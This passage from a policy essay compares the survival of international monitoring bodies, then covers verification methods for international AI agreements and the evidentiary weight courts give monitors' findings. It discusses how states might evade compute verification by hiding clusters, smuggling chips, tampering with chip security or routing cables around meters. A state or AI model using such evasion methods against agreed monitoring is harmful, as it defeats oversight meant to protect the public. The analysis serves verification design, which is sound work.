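They found no benefit from treaty clauses meant to make an organisation flexible, such as rules on withdrawal and amendment. Expiry dates may still be harmful, because their data grouped sunset clauses with amendment procedures, and only a sunset clause can end an organisation through inaction. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to after roughly a decade. The OPCW was 21 years old when its members voted to investigate the attacks in Syria.

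In a later study, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), Dijkstra and Debre counted an organisation as major if it had a large membership, strong legal powers or at least 50 staff. Ten per cent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. After checking the historical records, they put the number of major organisations that had died at about 21. The causes included war, a finished task, competition and mismanagement, and no single theory explained all the deaths.

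These studies are better evidence about the organisations that create monitors than about the monitors themselves. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies set up by other international organisations, including the UN panels, the JIM, the IIIM and both Iraq inspectorates. Debre and Dijkstra did not count consultants as staff, so they would have recorded almost no secretariat for a UN panel of eight consultants. The monitors also ended in ways that were unusual for treaty organisations. Five of the thirteen ended because a mandate lapsed, but only four of the more than 200 defunct treaty organisations ended because their founding treaties expired.

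An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (*Life, Death, or Zombie?*, 2018) studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and judged about 52 per cent to be alive and functioning and 10 per cent dead. The other 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating without making progress on their goals. UNMOVIC seems to fit this description closely in its last four years. Organisations that attracted good staff and could make policy independently were more likely to stay active.

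In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests judging an organisation's health by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record. That comparison would probably have missed the decline of the North Korea panel, which kept publishing reports while Russian and Chinese experts removed findings from them.

### Whether power explains survival better than design

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through the interests of powerful states, would say that the rules only reflect those interests. On this view, powerful states give secure mandates and large budgets to the bodies they value and keep the others weak, so a well-protected body would have lasted even without its protections. Debre and Dijkstra accept that this could explain their result, since a large secretariat may only show that major powers invested in the organisation.

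The North Korea panel supports this view, because Russia's interests changed before the 2024 veto while the panel's rules stayed the same. UNMOVIC also partly fits, since its inspectors did not return to Iraq after the invasion even though its mandate and income were secure.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's best evidence that power matters is a comparison of the Danube and Rhine commissions. Both had strong powers of their own. Germany stopped cooperating with the Danube commission in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940. After the war the Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the river, rejected Western proposals to revive it. The Rhine stayed under the control of the Western allies, and its commission still exists.

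Syria is harder for realists to explain. Russia opposed both the JIM and the OPCW's investigators, but could close only the JIM. The main difference was the voting rule, since Russia had a veto in the Security Council but not at the OPCW. A realist could answer that the United States, Britain and France wanted the OPCW investigations and had enough allies to win the vote, but this doesn't explain why the JIM closed, because those three governments and most of the Council had wanted to keep it too.

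Two other comparisons support this. Russia could end the OSCE mission in Ukraine but not the Moscow Mechanism inquiries. Russia and China could stop the Iran panel but could not keep the sanctions from returning.

The most powerful states have also struggled to close bodies they disliked. The United States and Britain had to wait four years to shut UNMOVIC. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, where American and British officials were designing a new monetary system, called for the BIS to be liquidated as soon as possible, but the bank is still open. Its independent income helped it survive, but so did lobbying by European central bankers and its agreement to hand over looted gold it had received from Germany.

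In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals did not generally raise the risk of death. The departure of a founding member did raise it, but organisations that economically powerful members left were more likely to survive, often because the departure led to reforms or the state later returned. This does not fit easily with the idea that organisations depend on their powerful members, although powerful states may mostly leave organisations that are sturdy enough to manage without them.

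States' interests seem to explain which of them attacked a monitor and when, but the rules determined whether a single opponent could close it. The realist argument is stronger as an explanation of how the rules came to exist, since powerful states can refuse a rule they expect to work against them.

The cases cannot settle the dispute. The link between needing renewal and closing is not strong evidence, even though five monitors picked at random from the thirteen would have only a 1 in 1,287 chance of being exactly the five that needed renewal. The thirteen come from well-known disputes, so they leave out many monitors that worked quietly or died without attracting attention. Russia helped to close all five, so they are not independent tests. Part of the pattern is also true by definition, because a refusal to renew can only end a body that needs renewal. The comparisons from Syria, Ukraine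 and Iran are better evidence, since the opponents and the dispute stayed much the same while the rules differed, but there are only three and Russia is an opponent in each.

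## What an AI monitor could measure, and whose consent it would need

Even a monitor that no state can shut down depends on access for much of its evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, sorts ten methods by the consent they require. National technical means, such as a state's own satellites and intelligence services, need little or no consent from the country under suspicion. Access-dependent methods need that country's approval, and hardware-dependent methods need rules on advanced chips.

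The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute. It assumes that states declare their large clusters (groups of chips that work together) and what they used them for. Existing rules in the EU, the United States and China already make developers report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. In Baker's scheme a monitor would have to establish four things:

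1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The state has no large undeclared cluster.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so in the way it was least likely to be caught. If, for illustration, a monitor caught nine false declarations in ten but only three hidden clusters in ten, a careful government would hide a cluster, and the monitor would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching it. The last two checks are also harder in principle, because they mean proving that something does not exist. Inspectors can prove a breach by finding one hidden cluster, but they can't prove that there are none, however many clean inspections they complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges.

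Baker and colleagues describe six "layers": security features inside the chips, network sensors, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle make all four checks on its own. They leave out satellite images because a determined government could get around them.

### What a large training run looks like from outside

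How much an outsider can see depends on the size of the run. Suppose a rule covers training runs of 10^26 operations, and each chip manages an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips alone would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site would need about 40 megawatts.

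A project of that size leaves traces. Satellites can photograph the building work, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images can show waste heat. Suppliers of transformers and cooling equipment keep records of orders. Other governments can collect much of this evidence without asking the host, although electricity grid meter readings would require the host's help or espionage. But a site using 40 megawatts could be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

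Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centres work on a single model. With 5,000 chips at each site, the example training run would take six sites of about 7 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch.

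### Counting and locating the chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory, and every later change of owner or location until someone destroyed it. Inspectors would check a random sample. Governments could require chip companies based in their countries to keep sales records, and would not need the consent of the buyers' governments to do so. Inspectors would need the host country's consent to confirm that chips are still at their recorded locations, and to trace chips already in use, which nobody registered when they were made.

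The registry would have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 29,000 chips in the example are less than 2 per cent of that, so losing track of one in fifty of that year's H100s would be enough to miss the run.

Evasion of current export controls suggests how hard it would be to track chips with a registry. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that investigates competition with China, found that Chinese buyers use sophisticated smuggling networks to get restricted chips, and that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade checks by chip factories. It also found that China gets around the controls through cloud services. A Chinese customer may be remotely using a chip that is in another country, where the registry lists it, so a registry would need to record customers as well as locations.

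Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays can cause it. Anyone who extracted the key could also answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better protection against tampering before this worked, but they say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The remote method is still politically attractive because no foreigner has to enter the building and it can disclose only a chip's general location.

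### Checking what the chips did

Signed usage records would be the most direct way to show what a chip has run. In an attestation, a chip or machine cryptographically signs a statement about what it is or what it has run, for example that it produced a certain model from certain code and data. The chip would need "secure boot", which stops it from running unapproved system software, so that its owner could not switch off the record-keeping. Developers have already built a limited version of these attestations.

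A chip's owner has a reason to tamper with it, and commercial chips have a poor record of resisting people with physical access to them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made. According to Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Another difficulty is that the United States and China would each have to trust chips from the other's suppliers.

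Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since both sides can inspect them and fit them to chips already in use. Network sensors would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. The most thorough version requires manufacturers to redesign the parts that connect the chips, and it fails if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

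Power meters and similar sensors are simpler. Analysts would look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, or for chips that used more electricity than those jobs needed. The readings are imprecise, and even a small error matters at a large site. If 10 per cent of the work at a 300,000-chip data centre remained unexplained, that would equal the output of 30,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 run in 100 days.

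A monitor could test whether a declaration is true by repeating part of the work. The developer would give its code, data and saved intermediate results to a facility that both sides trusted, though Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order". An inspector would pick random segments of the training, and computers there would rerun them to see whether the results roughly matched. The monitor would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state would control the outer room and everything that left it. Researchers still need better ways to detect records fabricated without doing the computation. Rerunning also cannot detect work the developer never declared, so Baker and colleagues pair it with power sensors.

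They are more hopeful about a physical restriction. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They could still use the chips to answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently train a large model across the groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep watching them, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

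### Testing the model itself

Counting operations does not show whether a model is dangerous, so an agreement might also require tests. The monitor has to know that it is testing the model the company uses, but the company would rather not hand that model over. The monitor would also want to keep its questions secret, because the company could train the model to answer them.

Confidential Computing may let both sides keep their secrets. The chip runs only a program that both have approved, and it releases only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, explains that one side can run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the right code ran on the right data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The chips may not yet be secure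 enough to withstand attack by a government. A secure test can also still measure a model poorly, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage.

Anyone can test a model sold to the public. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that an agreement might require approval for models a company uses only internally, and outsiders may not know these models exist.

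### What employees could reveal

People can sometimes provide information that sensors cannot. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of them might report a breach. Under a formal programme, staff could see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person and earn rewards for accurate reports. Without regular meetings, a government could stop a worried employee from reaching anyone.

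Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. In interviews, people may reveal a breach by contradicting one another. Nobody knows how reliable either method would be against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team, and that team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. A cheating government could remove that behaviour, but the people it used to do so would be potential whistleblowers.

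### How soon the methods could work

Few of these methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that most of the mechanisms they examined would need years of research. They thought one type of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips to monitor and restrict them, might take less than two years to design and test. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report from July 2025, is somewhat more optimistic. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it concludes that monitors could check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort, and that some agreements need only existing hardware.

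The two estimates are compatible, because both depend on political will. Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often make up for missing technology. A government that lets inspectors count chips and watch the cables does not have to wait for a tamper-proof chip. A monitor facing a hostile power is worse off, because engineers have not yet finished most of the methods that require the least cooperation from the host.

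By August 2026 engineers had begun trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which combines network sensors with re-running computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Those published failures are especially useful because both companies have an interest in presenting verification as achievable. Monitoring one rack is also very different from monitoring a 29,000-chip cluster whose owner is trying to deceive the monitor.

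### What remains after a state withdraws

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Whose consent | What is left after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply records | How many chips went to which buyers | Possible now, but smuggling weakens it | Chip-making states for sales; host for checks | Old inventory and new foreign sales |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites and their rough power supply | In use | None for satellites; host for meter readings | Satellite images |
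| Chip location checks | That a chip is within some distance | Needs more secure chips | Chip maker, operator and host | Last known locations |
| Signed usage records | Which code and data a chip used | Limited versions exist | Chip maker, operator and host | Records already handed over |
| Network sensors | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Small pilots | Operator and host | Readings already handed over |
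| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place | Small pilots | Developer and host | Earlier results |
| Supervised model tests | Whether a declared model passes | Limited pilots; tests still weak | Developer and host | Earlier results and tests of public models |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Ready, but reliability unknown | Host, for a formal programme | People who leave or make contact secretly |

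The host government appears in every row of the table. Baker's six layers protect against technical failure much better than against a government's withdrawal. Someone who defeats the chips' security must still get past the power sensors and the staff, but one government decides whether inspectors may enter, whether sensors stay connected and whether employees may talk to foreigners, so it can end most of the layers on the same day. National intelligence is the only layer designed to work without that government's cooperation, and an international monitor would have to rely on member states for it. Some whistleblowers would also still come forward.

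Companies can also refuse monitoring. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. No treaty requires this, so Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the US government could presumably forbid it from admitting a foreign monitor.

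The old inventory would still be useful for a while. If inspectors had counted a country's chips the week before it expelled them, other states would know roughly how large a run it could attempt. That knowledge would become outdated as the country made or smuggled in more chips, much as the IAEA's measurements of Iran's uranium did. Other states would also have little time to react, because the run in the example takes 100 days. Daley writes that a monitor provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

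One hardware method could keep working after inspectors leave. Chips could slow themselves down unless they regularly received a signed licence, and whoever issued the licences could stop sending them to a state that had withdrawn. This would work only on chips built with the lock, and only if nobody could tamper with them. Control of the licences also raises the veto problem again. If the supplier's government alone controlled them, a rival could shut down the buyer's data centres. If every party had to agree before a licence lapsed, the accused state could protect itself by refusing. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the monitor can see but not stop them. This would give warning of undeclared clusters without letting outsiders shut down chips remotely, but a state that withdrew could presumably also cut off the monitor's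 view.

### When capable models need less compute

All the outside signals in the example depend on the training run being large. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models.

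backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If they did, a 10^26 rule might still catch the most powerful models for now but miss others close behind them.

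Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. On the same assumptions as before, a run of that size needs about 2,900 chips, costing $87 million, and 4 megawatts of power for 100 days. Its data centre would be much harder to distinguish by satellite from the many ordinary ones that draw as much power. The run is also near the bottom of the range that Baker's scheme covers, thousands of chips working for several months. The lower threshold would formally cover more models, but the monitor would have to detect runs using a tenth as many chips and inspect many more sites.

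Anthropic's figure may not be typical. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. A less efficient developer might need more than 10^26 operations to match it. But better algorithms can spread through publication, theft or people changing jobs, none of which chip inspectors would see.

What counts as a training run is also changing. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, train one model on another's output and teach models to reason. A declaration that covered only the first stage would leave out much of what makes a modern model capable.

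Baker and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given ability to keep falling, and they do not think any fixed threshold can remain effective indefinitely. They think monitoring should concentrate on the newest and largest systems, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others can reproduce those abilities. This aim is more modest than preventing dangerous models altogether, and an agreement that adopted it would need to update its threshold often.

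A monitor could instead measure what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Each developer would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough to continue. Loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, which limits its use as a measure of danger. Relying on loss would also make a monitor more dependent on consent, because a state can estimate the size of a rival's data centre by satellite, but to learn a model's loss it needs the model itself or a trustworthy report from someone who has it.

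### When better monitoring is also better spying

A government that is complying with an agreement may still refuse access to protect other secrets. Daley considers a pact in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size, and a jointly run secretariat checks their records. The cluster under inspection might also serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show a rival how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

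To guard against hidden listening devices like those reported in Iraq, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open designs, keep the devices off the internet and take some apart at random. Daley's concern would remain even if every device did only what the parties had agreed. Honest usage reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's chips are. Analysts could use AI to combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn with future AI from data it hands over today.

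Daley argues that fear of spying can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying shares less, so the other side becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Better analysis tools help the monitor detect cheating, but they also help it extract information it was never supposed to have. A more capable monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

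His remedy is "filterability", meaning that the compliance signal can be separated from the secrets. A power sensor, for instance, might report only whether total use matched the declaration, and keep the hourly readings inside the building. The designers would have to state what else each channel could reveal, then test how much information leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. They would also limit how long the monitor kept data, and the inspected state could audit what the monitor had collected and passed on.

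Filtering makes the monitor's job harder, because a bare "no match" gives it little to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest that human auditors could receive limited extra detail, enough to see which part of a declaration looks wrong. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could do so against a state. Filters also can't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

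States have sometimes accepted the risk of sharing information that could help an attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were. But locations are easier to share than the details of how a laboratory trains its models.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper published on 24 November 2026, looks for arrangements that both countries might accept. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and names three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the methods above fall roughly into these groups, with inspectors and whistleblowers as oversight, signed records and re-run samples as proof, and sensors and chip tracking as infrastructure. The paper also considers how the two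 countries could develop verification tools they both trust. Joint development would deal with the suspicion that one side had built a spying device into the equipment, though either government could still refuse to install it.

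## How much weight the findings would carry

Even if the United States and China both trusted the monitoring equipment, other people would decide how to act on its readings. Judges, sanctions officials and companies would use the same report for different purposes, and a finding that satisfied one might be useless to another.

### What courts, governments and firms need

A court needs evidence that connects a specific party to a breach of a particular rule, and it needs to know how investigators obtained that evidence so that the accused can challenge it. A government deciding on sanctions can act sooner and on less evidence, although it may later have to defend its decision in court.

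Banks, insurers and cloud providers can drop a customer without proving anything, so they mostly need identifiers like those in the North Korea panel's reports. If a monitor reported that "a company in the Gulf" had trained an undeclared model, a cloud provider with hundreds of customers there could not act on it. With a company registration number, a billing name or the chips' serial numbers, it could search its records in minutes.

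Firms act on very little evidence, so a monitor that names companies has to be more careful than its readers require. A company named by mistake could lose its bank and cloud accounts within days, without a hearing.

A monitor's methods also affect how much governments tell it. Members of UN expert panels told the *High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions* that clear, public rules on evidence would make states feel more secure in dealing with panels, and so more willing to share information.

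### The standards of proof in use

UN sanctions panels follow guidance that a Security Council working group wrote in 2006. Under it, panels should rely on verified documents and on what their experts have seen themselves, and should otherwise look for several independent sources. The guidance is not strictly binding. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council took note of it "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note too. The guidance also covers method without setting a level of certainty, so two panels could both follow it and mean quite different things by a finding.

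Other bodies do set a level:

| Who applies it | Wording | Roughly what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW investigators in Syria; UN mission on Myanmar | "Reasonable grounds" | A careful person could reach this conclusion on the evidence |
| JIM, Syria | "Overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient" evidence | Three grades, with "sufficient" the minimum for a finding |
| EU courts reviewing sanctions | A "sufficiently solid factual basis" | At least one adequate reason for the sanctions stands up |
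| International Court of Justice (ICJ), in genocide cases | "Fully conclusive" evidence | Near certainty |
| Criminal courts, to convict | "Beyond reasonable doubt" | Near certainty |

The ICJ has used several other phrases for the standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* treats "fully conclusive evidence" and similar wordings as variations on a few basic standards, the highest of which is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

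The OPCW's investigators base their findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", the same standard the International Criminal Court uses to issue an arrest warrant. Their findings are therefore closer to grounds for an arrest than to a conviction. Nobody has turned the phrase into a percentage, and investigators would probably give different ones if asked.

The JIM's grades let readers distinguish strong findings from merely adequate ones, but the JIM did not keep to them. In its 2017 report on Khan Shaykhun, it wrote that it was "confident" that Syria's government was responsible, though none of the three grades used that word. The eleven-country team on North Korea has been similarly inconsistent, basing "high confidence" on different grounds in different reports.

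An AI verification body could set its standards of proof in advance and attach a consequence to each. Reasonable grounds might be enough to demand an explanation or an inspection, but a public accusation that could lead to a country losing its chip supply should require stronger evidence.

### How the International Court of Justice has used UN reports

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the ICJ's judges said that the weight they give a report depends on whether its source is neutral, how it was produced and what kind of material it contains. They give the most weight to facts that have been through something like a trial. In the Democratic Republic of Congo's case against Uganda, decided in 2005, they gave special attention to a Ugandan judicial inquiry that had cross-examined witnesses. They also used reports by a UN panel of experts on the looting of Congo's minerals, but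 did not make clear whether those reports counted on their own or only supported the inquiry.

At the compensation stage of the same case, the judges decided to appoint their own experts, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court to arrange for an expert opinion* (2020). In 2022 they ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. A case note, *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v. Uganda*, still criticises them for relying too heavily on UN reports. Lawfare collects similar complaints about the Court's earlier rulings. Judge Van den Wyngaert of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted the Court to examine UN documents more rigorously, and another critic warned that the work behind such documents could rest on selective or biased witnesses.

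Lack of access can also weaken a report. In a 2024 judgment in a case between Ukraine and Russia, the ICJ treated UN findings on Crimea with caution because the monitors had been unable to go there. Reports by any other monitor that a government keeps out could be treated the same way.

A more recent case suggests that a body's findings can still carry weight when the state under investigation shuts it out. At the International Court of Justice, The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. A UN fact-finding mission, which Myanmar never allowed into the country, reported in 2018 on the basis of "reasonable grounds", according to UN News (2026). Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) called the mission the "gravitational centre" of the dispute over evidence. Unlike in the Bosnian case,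 the judges had no findings from a criminal tribunal to rely on. Myanmar's lawyers argued that the mission was biased and that its conclusions fell short of the proof needed for a finding of genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*.

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found against Myanmar by nine votes to six. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Court had found a state guilty of committing genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the majority was "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy, and accepted estimates of at least 10,000 deaths and about 392 damaged or destroyed villages. Both numbers match the UN mission's, but the Court also had other sources. The Court's *The Gambia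 v. Myanmar* (2026) has separate sections on witnesses who testified in person, written statements, material from a second UN investigative body and Myanmar's failure to cooperate.

The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain them. In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) argues that courts need a method for testing such alternatives, asking first whether the evidence supports the other explanation and then whether that explanation excludes the crime.

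Both questions would come up in a dispute over AI. Suppose a data centre used far more power than its declared work required, and the operator blamed a surge in customer traffic. Investigators would first check whether billing records showed a surge. Even if the records showed one, the operator could have served those customers and trained a banned model in the same month. An AI treaty could ban certain training runs whatever the developer intended, so investigators would not have to prove intent, which is the hardest part of a genocide case.

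The ICJ could hear the Rohingya case only because a clause in the Genocide Convention sends disputes to it. The United States and China both opted out of that clause when they joined the convention, so they would be unlikely to accept a similar one for AI. The weight of a finding against either of them would depend far more on governments and firms than on the ICJ.

### What EU and national courts have required

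EU courts have struck down sanctions even when they came from the UN. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the Security Council's committee on al-Qaida had listed him. In its 2013 judgment in *Commission v Kadi*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU had to show that the reasons for listing him were well founded, and that Kadi did not have to disprove them. The EU lost because it had no evidence beyond the UN's summary of reasons.

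A detailed UN report puts the EU in a stronger position to defend its sanctions in court. In *Badica and Kardiam v Council* (2017), the EU's General Court upheld an asset freeze on two linked diamond traders, in a case that drew on the work of the UN panel on the Central African Republic.

The closest precedent for a case about a secret data centre is *Council v Fulmen* (2013). The EU had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at the Fordow enrichment site before the world knew the site existed. The evidence came from confidential sources, and the Council of the EU would not produce it even to the judges, who annulled the sanctions. The EU's General Court has since adopted a procedure for receiving secret evidence, but a government still has to be willing to use it.

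British judges have been more willing to rely on secret material. When the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia in court, it cited the UN panel on Yemen, which had documented 119 coalition sorties that it linked to violations of the laws of war. In 2017 the High Court preferred the Defence Ministry's assessment. It noted that some of the outside investigators had not been to Yemen, while the ministry had imagery and coalition flight data, part of which the judges examined in closed session. The Court of Appeal ruled against the government in 2019 because ministers had never tried to establish whether past strikes broke the law. Public reports had helped to show that the government should have answered that question, though the court did not decide that the panel was right.

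A panel can also correctly find a breach without proving the offence a prosecutor charges. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, with Cuban weapons hidden under sugar, and the UN panel on North Korea concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions. Singapore prosecuted Chinpo Shipping, which had paid about $72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. Singapore's High Court overturned the sanctions conviction in 2017 because prosecutors had not shown that the payment could contribute to the nuclear and weapons programmes the regulation covered. An AI monitor that wanted prosecutors to use its work would have to know what national laws prohibit.

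### Reports from outside the UN

The ICJ's tests favour neutral authors. This would count against a body like the eleven-country team, whose members are governments in dispute with the state they investigate. Human rights groups met a similar objection in the Rohingya case. According to Courthouse News, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, told the judges that they could not assume a campaign group's report proved a fact just because someone had cited it for that fact. His side wanted such reports treated as hearsay. The Gambia asked the court to give one group's reports "substantial weight", arguing that satellite images and survivors' testimony agreed with them (Fortify Rights (2026)).

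The Gambia's argument depends on the sources being independent. If a UN report and a campaign group's report both rest on the same refugees' accounts, the second adds little to the first. Similarly, two governments that cite the same intercepted message have only one piece of evidence between them.

EU courts care less about who wrote a report. In sanctions cases, they accept press articles and other public sources because the EU cannot send investigators into the countries concerned, but they examine what those sources show. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the EU's first sanctions on two Russian businessmen, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, because the evidence did not support the reasons given. An AI monitor outside the UN could therefore supply evidence for European sanctions, provided that it included proof for each claim about a company.

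### Keeping digital evidence intact

Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence since its collection. Investigators can seal a gas cylinder in a bag, but anyone with access to a log file can change it without leaving a visible mark. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. If someone alters even one digit of the file, a newly calculated hash won't match the original.

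For a power meter in a data centre, the procedure could work like this:

1. The meter signs each reading with a secret key that never leaves the device.
2. Every hour it calculates a hash of the readings, mixing in random digits so that nobody can work out the readings by guessing.
3. It sends the hash to the monitor, the host government and at least one rival government. The readings stay in the building.
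4. If a dispute arises, the host hands over the readings and the random digits, and everyone recalculates the hash.
5. From then on, the monitor records who receives each copy.

The host could not quietly rewrite the log, because other governments would already hold the hash. It could destroy the readings or refuse to release them, but everyone would know they had existed. Any government could check the signatures with a public key, without trusting the monitor. Readers of the eleven-country team's reports cannot check a figure credited to an unnamed member state in this way.

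A valid signature does not prove that a meter reading is accurate. If the operator had run a second cable around the meter, it would have signed a false total. Someone might also have extracted the key and used it to sign false readings. A court would probably want to hear from the people who installed and inspected the device, as it would for signed statements from the chips.

### Secret sources and the right of reply

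The first hint of a hidden training run might well come from a spy, an intercepted message or a frightened employee. Baker and colleagues say one of the main disadvantages of national intelligence is that it is hard to verify. A monitor could treat such a hint as a lead, as the North Korea panel did, and publish only findings backed by evidence it can show. Without such evidence, it could pass its suspicion on to governments, but that suspicion would not have met the standard of evidence in *Fulmen*.

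Some evidence can be shown to the parties but not to the public. The UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar gave material to both sides in the Rohingya case, but only after its sources had given informed consent and it had judged that sharing would put nobody at risk (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, *Q&A The Gambia v. Myanmar public hearings*, 2026). Giving the accused the same material as the accuser makes the evidence easier to defend, but the consent requirement lets a source keep even the most important item out of the case.

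Companies would need a right of reply, because many discrepancies will have innocent causes. A data centre might have fewer chips than it declared because some broke and nobody updated the list. The company can only explain this if the monitor shows it the numbers, and those numbers could reveal which employee talked to the monitor. The monitor should also secure the logs, or at least their hashes, before it tells the company what it suspects. If a government forbids its company to answer, the monitor could say so when it publishes the finding, and readers could judge the lack of a reply for themselves.

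### Why most alarms could be false

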